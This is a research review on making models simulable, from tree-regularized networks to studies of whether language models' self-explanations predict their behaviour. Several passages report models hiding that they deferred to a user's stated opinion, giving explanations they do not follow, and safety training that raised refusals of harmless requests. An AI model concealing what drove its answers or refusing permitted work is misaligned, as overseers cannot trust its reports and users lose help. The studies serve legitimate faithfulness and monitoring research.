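Wu and colleagues first compared the three penalties on points in a square, labelled by whether they lay above a parabola. They flipped 10% of the labels near the curve to make the network more likely to learn noise. Strong L1 and L2 penalties produced nearly straight boundaries that fitted the curve poorly. The tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical steps, because each test in a tree compares one input with a threshold. At average path lengths below five, networks trained with the tree penalty had a higher AUC than those trained with L1 or L2.

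The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a series of measurements one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with the tree penalty than with L1 or L2, at similar path lengths.

| Task | Data | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sepsis in intensive care | 11,786 patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV: low count of immune cells | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
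| HIV: trouble keeping to medication | the same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Consonants such as "b" and "g" in speech | 630 speakers | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

These ranges are approximate. In their longer 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues instead put the sepsis gains at 0.05 to 0.15 for path lengths of 20 to 30.

The penalty may still reduce predictive performance, even when it does better than L1 and L2. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives results for a sepsis network with 100 hidden units at several values of λ. The table below shows the network's AUC for predicting which patients need mechanical ventilation, along with path lengths averaged over the five outcomes it predicts.

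| Model | Average path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the penalty | 18.8 | 0.878 |
| Network, λ = 70 | 12.2 | 0.881 |
| Network, λ = 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.834 |
| Network, λ = 5,000 | 5.2 | 0.675 |
| Network, λ = 8,000 | 2.7 | 0.503 |
| Decision tree trained on the correct answers | 15.2 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 6.5 | 0.824 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy sharply, and when the tree imitating the network averaged fewer than three tests, the network did no better than chance. A plain logistic regression, which a tree averaging only 6.5 tests could imitate, was far more accurate than the network whose tree averaged about five. On the speech data, the AUC also fell, from 0.96 at 69 tests without the penalty to 0.90 at 28 tests and 0.71 at 17. Wu and colleagues say that their method makes models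 easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power", but this is true of these networks only while the paths are still fairly long.

They also tried a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model makes a first prediction and the network corrects it. The Markov model assigns each time step to one of 50 states, and the penalty applied only to the network. For ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a total of 28 tests for the five outcomes, compared with about 60 for the network alone. But someone simulating the hybrid would also have to run the Markov model, and the path length doesn't include that work.

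### A separate tree for each region

A single tree may have to be very large to imitate an accurate network everywhere. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate tree to the same network in each. Experts choose the regions in advance, so that readers can tell which tree applies. For the intensive-care data, doctors suggested three levels of a standard organ-failure score or five types of care unit. For the HIV data, the regions were four ranges of the patient's initial immune-cell count.

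Penalising the sum of the regions' average path lengths worked badly. Suppose the tree for surgical patients averages two tests and the tree for medical patients averages eight. Training can reduce the sum by two by shortening the medical tree, or by giving every surgical patient the same answer, which requires no tests. Wu and colleagues found that simple regions often ended up with a single answer while others stayed complicated, so they penalised only the region with the longest average path.

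This meant that two regions could alternate as the worst. While the penalty simplified one, the other grew more complicated because that improved accuracy. Training took about 900 epochs, nine times as many as with other penalties. Sparsemax solved this problem. It is a function that divides the penalty among the few worst regions and ignores the rest. For path lengths of 8.0, 7.6 and 3.0, it gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Training then took about as many epochs as usual.

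The regional version needs one surrogate per region. Wu and colleagues report that even the single surrogate in the original method was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended with different networks. They had earlier described the trees as stable, because seven of ten runs on an invented dataset gave the same tree under a strong penalty. To make training more reliable, they created extra training pairs for the surrogates by mixing recent weight settings, pruned the trees, and removed the randomness from tree fitting. The extra pairs reduced the surrogates' mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015.

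They tested the result on an invented task with five adjoining rectangles, some shifted up and others down. The network had only 250 noisy training points but was given the locations of the regions.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Worst region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
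| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Knowing the regions is an advantage on a task built from five regions. Wu and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by giving the single-tree version the region number as an extra input on four public datasets, but the extra input didn't help. The regional version was more accurate on those datasets at average path lengths between about three and eight. It also did better on the intensive-care and HIV data, where the single-tree penalty often left the network almost unchanged or made it inaccurate. These later results are a reason for caution about the original method, since they come from largely the same researchers.

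The public datasets had no regions defined by experts, so a clustering algorithm divided each dataset into five groups of similar cases. A reader would first have to compare up to 17 features with the centre of each group to find which group a case belongs to. The path length doesn't include this step, which most people would find harder than following the tree. The organ-failure regions don't have this problem if the score is already on the patient's chart.

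### Whether a person can simulate the network

In the 2018 experiments, fidelity on real data ranged from 0.81 for deaths in hospital among sepsis patients to 0.93 for several other outcomes. A reader who follows the tree perfectly would therefore predict the network's output incorrectly in 7% to 19% of cases. The regional trees had fidelities between 0.88 and 0.91.

Wu and colleagues say that perfect fidelity would be undesirable, because the network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult cases. That freedom makes sense if the aim is accurate predictions with a rough explanation. But it is a serious problem for a patient or an attorney who wants to check one decision, because difficult cases are probably the ones people dispute, and the tree doesn't show which cases are difficult. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for asking questions about decision trees, offers a partial remedy by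 estimating fidelity separately at each leaf. A reader who reaches a leaf with 70% fidelity knows to be careful, but still can't tell whether the tree differs from the network in that case.

The penalty also ignores how often the tree disagrees with the network, because it counts only the tree's tests. In the sepsis experiments, every leaf had to contain at least 1,000 training examples, roughly 1% of the hours of patient data. Unusual behaviour that affects a smaller group can't have its own leaf, so it may lower fidelity without lengthening the tree. The fidelity figures are also hard to judge for rare outcomes because they come without a baseline. If a network predicts death for only 10% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival has a fidelity of 0.90.

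The trees' paths are also long for a person to follow. Wu and colleagues count average path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. At five seconds per test, 25 tests take about two minutes, and some paths are longer than the average. A path of 25 tests takes 77 operations by Slack and colleagues' count. Nobody could apply the speech trees' tests by listening, because the inputs are 26 numbers that a computer derives from the sound wave.

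Wu and colleagues showed the trees to a few doctors but did not test whether people could predict the networks' outputs. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because its tests concerned breathing. He found the tree for deaths in hospital odd because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk. Wu and colleagues value this as a discovery about the model, but fidelity was lowest for this outcome, so the oddity may come from the tree rather than the network. In the regional study, an HIV physician "was able to simulate the model's logic", according to the 2019 paper, which gives no score or time. A more informative comparison involved only one clinician and one pair of trees for high-risk patients. The clinician preferred the tree from the regularised network to the one trained directly on the data because it used more genetic information about the virus.

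The experiments therefore show that the penalty shortens the trees that imitate a network, but not how accurately people can use those trees to predict the network's output.

### Penalties learned from people's answers

Path length is the researchers' guess at what makes a model hard to simulate. Two other teams tried to learn the penalty from people instead.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, surveyed 334 people about randomly generated mathematical formulas. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four concerned simulability, such as which of four numbers was closest to a formula's output. The other four asked about its general behaviour, such as whether it could become negative. People also rated their confidence. The researchers grouped similar formulas, multiplied the share of correct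 answers by the average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the resulting 73 data points:

```
score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations
        − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations
        − 4.5 × non-arithmetic operations nested in one another
```

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. The formula x + y + z has five parts and two operations, so it scores 77.1. The formula sin(cos(x)) has only three parts but scores 66.2, because it nests one non-arithmetic operation in another. A penalty on size alone would score sin(cos(x)) higher than x + y + z. The model explained about half the variation in scores, so it is a rough guide to what people find difficult.

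Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones. One search balanced prediction error against the learned score, and another balanced error against formula size. Among the more accurate formulas from each search, those found with the learned score had lower error on most datasets but were often longer. On an airfoil dataset, for example, the typical error was 0.52 with 13 parts using the learned score, compared with 0.59 with five parts using size.

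The researchers suggest that the learned score helped because it depends on four features instead of one, which kept the formulas in the search more varied. If so, the lower error isn't evidence that the score captures human understanding. The researchers looked at the final formulas and judged them more interpretable, but did not test people on them. The survey also combined simulability with other knowledge about formulas, so the score doesn't measure only how well people compute outputs.

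In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues measured simulation directly. They trained hundreds of models and kept those above a chosen accuracy. They then timed how long people took to work out one model's outputs, and used a statistical model to predict the times for similar, untested models. For the next test, they chose a model that might plausibly be the fastest to simulate. This method selects among trained models instead of adding a penalty during gradient descent, but it serves the same purpose.

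Seven machine-learning researchers tested decision trees for census records, and nine tested trees for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms. Each search had ten rounds of eight questions. Response times fell as the search went on, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. The search settled on trees with few nodes and short paths for mushrooms, but trees with few distinct features for the census. This suggests that the best automatic measure depends on the task, although two small searches can't establish it. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that choosing models by the right measure, calculated on a few inputs, often gave better models than choosing by the wrong measure calculated on all of them.

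A pilot study with online workers gives a more direct reason to doubt path length. People took an average of 31.6 seconds with a tree of medium path length and 30.9 seconds with one of high path length. The margins of error overlap, so there could be a real difference, and the trees may have differed in other ways. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with this many online workers would cost about $1,000.

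Their method can also handle neural networks, by fitting a small tree around each input and timing people on that tree. But they tried this only with automatic measures instead of people. So neither team used a neural network to test a penalty learned from people.

### Penalty or constraint

A rule list or small tree that makes the decisions itself has exact fidelity. For a penalised network, raising the penalty weight λ can bring fidelity close to 1, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy then falls.

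Wu and colleagues report that their regularised networks predict better than standalone decision trees with similar path lengths. However, the AUC they report is for the network, while the reader computes predictions from the tree that imitates it, whose accuracy may differ. If a network is right on 90% of yes/no cases and its tree agrees with it on 90%, the tree's own accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a linear formula fitted to a neural network's predictions of medical insurance costs, which scored 0.92 for agreement with the network but predicted the actual costs poorly.

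The lender could resolve the mismatch by using the tree to make decisions, and the network would then only have helped to train the tree. To show that this works better than training a tree directly, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of the two trees. Wu and colleagues instead compare the network with the directly trained tree.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that converts any random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs, but that tree can still be too large for a person to follow. Trees fitted to networks after ordinary training can also be very large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees that imitate the controllers of cooperating agents have about 1,800 tests at a depth limit of 15 and 4,200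 at a limit of 20.

The two approaches also scale differently. CORELS depends on a manageable list of candidate conditions. A path-length penalty needs no such list and works with any network that learns by gradient descent, including networks for long time series, but it is limited by the size of its surrogate. If each of the 41,400 weights in the sepsis network feeds into each of the surrogate's 25 hidden units, the surrogate has more than a million weights, about 25 times as many as the sepsis network, although Wu and colleagues say that the surrogate will generally be much smaller than the main network. A surrogate 25 times larger than the main network would be impractical for networks with billions of weights.

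Recent work has mostly combined trees and networks in other ways. *TreePIN²* (2026) converts a fitted tree into a network and then trains all the weights, so the tree may no longer describe the finished network. *REALM* (2026) also uses regions, but it fits simple models after training and takes the regions from the network's internal activity instead of from experts.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a "soft" tree to plan bridge maintenance. A soft tree sends each input partly down both branches of a test, so it can be trained by gradient descent. During training, an L1 penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The method then converts the soft tree into an ordinary one, in which each test picks a single branch, and removes tests whose weights are almost zero. If the converted tree makes the decisions, a reader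 can compute them exactly. Some tests may still use a weighted sum of several features, which is much harder for people than comparing one number with a threshold.

*MoRE-LLM* (2025) penalises how often a model needs its opaque part. A gate sends each input either to a set of rules or to a black-box classifier, and the training cost includes

```
−log(share of the decision that the gate gives to the rules)
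```

which is zero when the rules decide alone and grows as the black box takes over. With an optional all-or-nothing gate, the rules give the exact output for every input they receive. Simulability then becomes a matter of coverage instead of fidelity, and the reader gets no answer for the remaining inputs. The gate is itself a learned model, however, so the software may have to tell the reader which part made the decision.

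## Explanations that language models write about themselves

A chat model accepts any text and can answer with any text, so no small decision tree could imitate all of its behaviour. But it can write explanations of its own decisions. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might write, "I refused because the applicant has missed a payment." The two main kinds of self-explanation are a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and a post-hoc explanation, which it writes afterwards.

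The lender's sentence looks like a line from a rule list, so a reader would probably apply it to the next applicant with a missed payment, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the model will.

### Generality and precision

In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced a way to measure how often people correctly infer a model's answers to new questions from its explanation of an earlier answer. A language model first answers a question and explains its answer. Other language models read the explanation and write related questions. People then use the explanation to infer how the first model will answer each new question, or mark the question as unsimulatable. The first model then answers the new questions so that its answers can be compared with what people inferred.

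The results give two scores, both calculated only on the questions that people could simulate:

```
precision  = share of questions where the inference matches the model's answer
generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the questions
```

Precision is the same as agreement in the earlier definition of simulability. Generality measures how varied the questions are.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly.

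| New question | Reader infers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | no |
| Can bats fly? | cannot tell | not counted |

The reader is right about one of three questions, so precision is 1/3. The score is low because the explanation leads the reader to predict the wrong answers, not because it is false about birds. If the model had also answered "yes" for penguins and ostriches, precision would be 1. Generality depends on how similar the questions are. One simple measure of similarity divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain, ignoring common words such as "can". Each pair shares "fly" and contains three different words in total, so the similarity is 1/3 and generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

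Word counts are a crude guide to variety. The narrower explanation "birds of prey can fly", tested on hawks, falcons and ospreys, would also have a generality of 2/3, so the researchers also used a measure that compares the meanings of whole questions. Generality differs from coverage, because an explanation could apply to a few very different questions but not to most others.

Readers don't always agree on what an explanation implies. The researchers told them to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own general knowledge for anything it left out. For example, a reader who sees the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" should infer that the model will say pigs can too. A model that wrongly treats pigs as herbivores would fail this test even if it applied its explanation consistently.

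The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly was hard to find there. In a second task, the models chose which of two replies people had preferred, and GPT-4 also acted as the simulator. Precision was 85% to 86% for GPT-3.5 and 92% to 93% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were not clearly better than post-hoc explanations on either task.

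Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.02 or less). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

These scores are hard to interpret because there is no baseline for readers who saw no explanations. The models answered about 76% of the original yes/no questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations and gave the true answers might have done nearly as well. But the explanations did affect readers' inferences, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

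### Predicting parts of a longer text

A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small units and checked the new inputs and outputs for each one. If a model explains that its summary should include the key event and any quotations, a new article is simulatable if it contains both. Precision is the share of these units that appear in the model's summary of that article. For medical advice, the units are facts about the patient, which must appear in the new question, and recommendations, which must appear in the new answer.

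With GPT-4 as the annotator, the results for three models were:

| Task | Model | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| News summaries | GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| News summaries | Llama 3 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Medical advice | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Medical advice | GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Medical advice | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

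Generality was also higher for news (about 0.6 to 0.7) than for medical advice (0.2). Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models describe their behaviour better on tasks that require a skill than on those that require knowledge. A small change in a patient's symptoms can also change the right advice completely.

The explanations may contribute little to the high scores for news. Almost any summary of a news article includes the key event, so a reader could predict this without the explanation, and the experiment has no baseline measuring how often readers would do so. The medical scores are less reliable because GPT-4 split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of those for news. Even so, when the researchers gave a model its original explanation while it answered the new question, precision rose to 1.00. This suggests that the medical scores are low mainly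 because models don't follow their explanations.

### Tests with a baseline

Three studies from 2026 compare predictions with and without self-explanations, and all three found gains.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reused the yes/no questions from the 2023 study and varied how the new questions were made. Language models wrote some of them. The researchers made others by altering the originals in ways drawn from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. They could replace "all birds" with "some birds", swap a key term for a related one, add background facts, or reverse an assumption in the question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 explained their own answers.

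Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker simulator by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger simulator had less room to improve because it already predicted more answers without help. The gains also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Swapping a term usually produced the largest gains for the weaker simulator, while changing words such as "all" and "some" produced some of the largest for the stronger one.

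The simulators could also decline to guess. On questions with added background, the weaker one was right only 41% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from chance, so the accuracy figure presumably includes missing guesses as errors. Explanations may therefore have improved accuracy partly by leading simulators to guess more often. People in the study also predicted more accurately when given GPT-4's explanations, in a test of 50 questions.

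#### Word lists and written reasons

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about short passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exact matches across 1,204 pairs of questions.

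| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important words | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Most important sentence and its key words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The list of words was useless, which fits the argument about feature lists. Fluent writing didn't help much either. But the most important sentence produced a large gain, even though it doesn't give a procedure for answering another question.

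Chains of thought may have helped partly by supplying facts about the passage. In one successful case, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama 3.

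#### Eighteen recent models

The broadest positive evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes/no decisions about short descriptions of people or situations. The seven datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

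Each of the 7,000 tests paired a description with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as simulators. They saw the first description, the tested model's answer and the second description, and predicted the second answer with and without the explanation. Because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

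```
normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
                  / (1 − accuracy without)
```

For example, an increase from 80% to 86% is a normalised gain of 30%, because the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain varied from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found, with other tests, that the faithfulness of self-explanations depends heavily on the model and the dataset.

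In 5% to 15% of cases, all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations should allow for this variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated its effect for two models by calculating the score of a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer. The highest possible normalised gains were 78% and 91%, while the measured gains were about 35% for both models, so most of the error has other causes.

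Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, and explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. They take the difference as evidence that models have privileged information about themselves. If so, most of the gain still comes from reasons that another capable model could have suggested.

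### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

If researchers can score an explanation by how well it predicts a model's behaviour, they can also use the score in training. Two methods from 2026 do this in different ways.

| | Counterfactual Simulation Training | Self-CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | reasoning about one question | a rule for a whole category of requests |
| What the simulator or judge sees | the question, reasoning, answer and a changed question | the rule, a request and the model's response |
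| What earns the reward | a correct prediction of the answer to the changed question | a response that follows the rule |
| What training is meant to change | the reasoning | the rule, the response or both |

#### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on two kinds of question pairs. In the first, the original question contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the changed question leaves it out. In the second, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only related questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator could not succeed just by solving the task itself.

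The model answers the changed question once. It answers the original question once, or 16 times for related questions. It writes a chain of thought each time. The simulator reads the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. Reasoning that leads to a correct prediction becomes a positive example. If none does, the model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the positive examples more likely and the failed ones less likely, and weights examples according to whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. To keep the model's behaviour stable, the training data also includes some of its existing answers to the changed questions.

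For cues, Hase and Potts used a score that combines two rates:

```
score = √(share of influential cues detected
          × share of harmless cues correctly dismissed)
```

A simulator that never predicts that a cue influenced the answer scores zero, even if cues rarely do. On four datasets, training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points. On one dataset, the share of influential cues that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

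One question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it. The user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered "no" and explained that the act was minor, without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it still answered "no", but wrote that it would normally say "yes" and was adjusting its answer to match the user's view. The training discourages the model from hiding that it defers to users, but not from deferring.

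The gains on related questions were much smaller, about two points. On two of four datasets, the reasoning became more useful, as its advantage over seeing the answer alone grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On the other two, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. A fifth dataset, of general knowledge questions, showed no improvement.

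The effect of cue training carried over to new cues and datasets, but training did little for cues that argue against an answer, where the score rose only from 53 to 57. The effect also did not carry over between cues and related questions. The model seems to have learned to report a certain kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring but falls well short of a general ability to explain itself.

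#### Self-CTRL

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for general rules about its behaviour instead of reasons for single answers. In one context, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters describes how it handles a category of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. In another, it responds to a specific request from that category. It writes each text without seeing the other. Several copies of the model, each told to follow a different ethical theory, then judge whether the response complies with the rule, and their average score is the reward. The different theories are meant to penalise vague rules, because the judges are likely to interpret such rules differently.

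The researchers can use the reward in three ways. Explanation training compares several rules with one response and favours the rules that fit it. Behaviour training compares several responses with one rule, and mixed training does both.

To test the results, Pres and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. They also measured how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, succeeded. The rate was 15% before training.

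| Training | Normalised gain from the rules | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | somewhat below 15% |
| Mixed | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 0.5% |

Behaviour training made the model safer but raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%, and the model's rules misled the simulator more than before. Explanation training made the rules far more informative. In a further test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.

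A model can be self-consistent without giving a useful explanation. It could say that it refuses everything and then do so, and in early attempts the rules often became just "be safe". Pres and colleagues therefore asked for two or three sentences stating what the model will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions. They also penalised unnecessary refusals during behaviour training. The data must also include both requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. Qwen3-8B, a more permissive model, refused so few requests that a vague rule scored as well as a specific one.

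Explanation training can also work without a language model as judge. In a simpler experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads. A stated chance such as 0.7 completely describes how a coin behaves, so a computer can score it exactly. The model learned to produce suitable sequences for every coin, but for half of them it had no training in stating the chance. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating chances that fitted its own flips. On ten coins left out of this training, R², a measure of how closely the stated chances matched the flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true chances of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

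### Trained explanations that misled strong simulators

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit for behaviour in realistic conversations. Its software, CHIVE, looks for surprising responses to ordinary prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

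Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these investigations to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour. A simulator then read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the response. The five simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the simulators. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to explanations that were specific and confident but often wrong. A strong simulator already predicts well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation is more likely to make its prediction worse. In a separate test with cues, the trained Qwen3-8B's explanations were nearly as likely to list a user's opinion as an influence when it had not affected the answer (82%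 of cases) as when it had (84%).

Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to imitate written reports of the investigations. A model can learn the style of such a report, with its precise causes and experiments, without learning which cause applies. No simulator scored the explanations during training, so this result doesn't show that rewarding good predictions backfires.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an edit would change their response. Both improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8. This isn't evidence that the models used privileged information about themselves, because in a test with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, a model trained on data about the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

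#### Why the results conflict

The conflict with Mayne and colleagues is clearest for untrained models, whose explanations helped simulators in one study but not in the other. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the tasks did. Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on a short list of features, while CHIVE looks for unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts.

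This is plausible because a patient description with nine features has few possible causes for the model's answer, so an explanation that mentions several of them will often include the one that changes. In a long prompt, almost any phrase could be the cause. Other results also support this, including the wide variation between datasets in the study by Mayne and colleagues and the gap between cues and related questions in the study by Hase and Potts.

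But the two tasks also differ in how the researchers selected the cases. CHIVE keeps behaviour that seems surprising, which probably favours cases where the obvious explanation is wrong. Mayne and colleagues used ordinary records, for which the obvious explanation may often be right. Their finding that other models' explanations work almost as well supports this interpretation. How well explanations work may therefore depend on whether the model's behaviour is conventional, rather than on whether the input is a list of features or a conversation.

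Differences between simulators are less likely to explain the studies' different results. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their simulators were not the most capable available, and stronger ones might have gained less from the explanations. But the untrained models' explanations in the August study didn't help weak simulators either. None of these studies tested the same models and simulators on both ordinary and surprising cases with both kinds of input, a test that would show which difference matters.

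### How far the reward resembles a rule-list constraint

Pres and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is easy to simulate: the model refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a rule list with one rule and a default:

```
if the prompt contains "bomb", refuse
else comply
```

Anyone can apply this explanation to any prompt by searching for the word. The policy it describes would be bad, as Pres and colleagues point out, but an accurate statement of it would show exactly where the model refuses too much or too little. Without the words "only if", the explanation would not cover prompts that don't contain the word.

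Most self-explanations are much less complete. "I refuse requests that encourage discrimination" has the form of a rule, but readers have to decide what counts as encouraging discrimination. The trained model's reasoning about the doughnut states the model's answer with and without the user's opinion, so readers can predict the output for only those two inputs. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures seemed to determine the output for many more inputs, but the model didn't follow it when the men and women swapped places.

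CORELS can return only rule lists, which always state a procedure, but a simulation reward doesn't restrict the form of an explanation. It favours any text that leads a particular simulator to the right answer on the sampled inputs, whether that text is a rule, a hint or a useful fact. The model can also fail to follow its explanation on inputs that were not sampled in training.

The simulation reward is more like the tree penalty of Wu and colleagues, which also encourages a property during training without guaranteeing it. Unlike that penalty, however, the reward doesn't penalize length. When Hase and Potts used the reward without rewriting, the average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133.

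Behaviour training in Self-CTRL comes closest to a constraint, because it changes the model to fit a stated rule. A developer could enforce a rule as definite as the one about "bomb" with a few lines of ordinary code, without training the model. Training is useful for rules that require judgement, which a reader can't apply mechanically.
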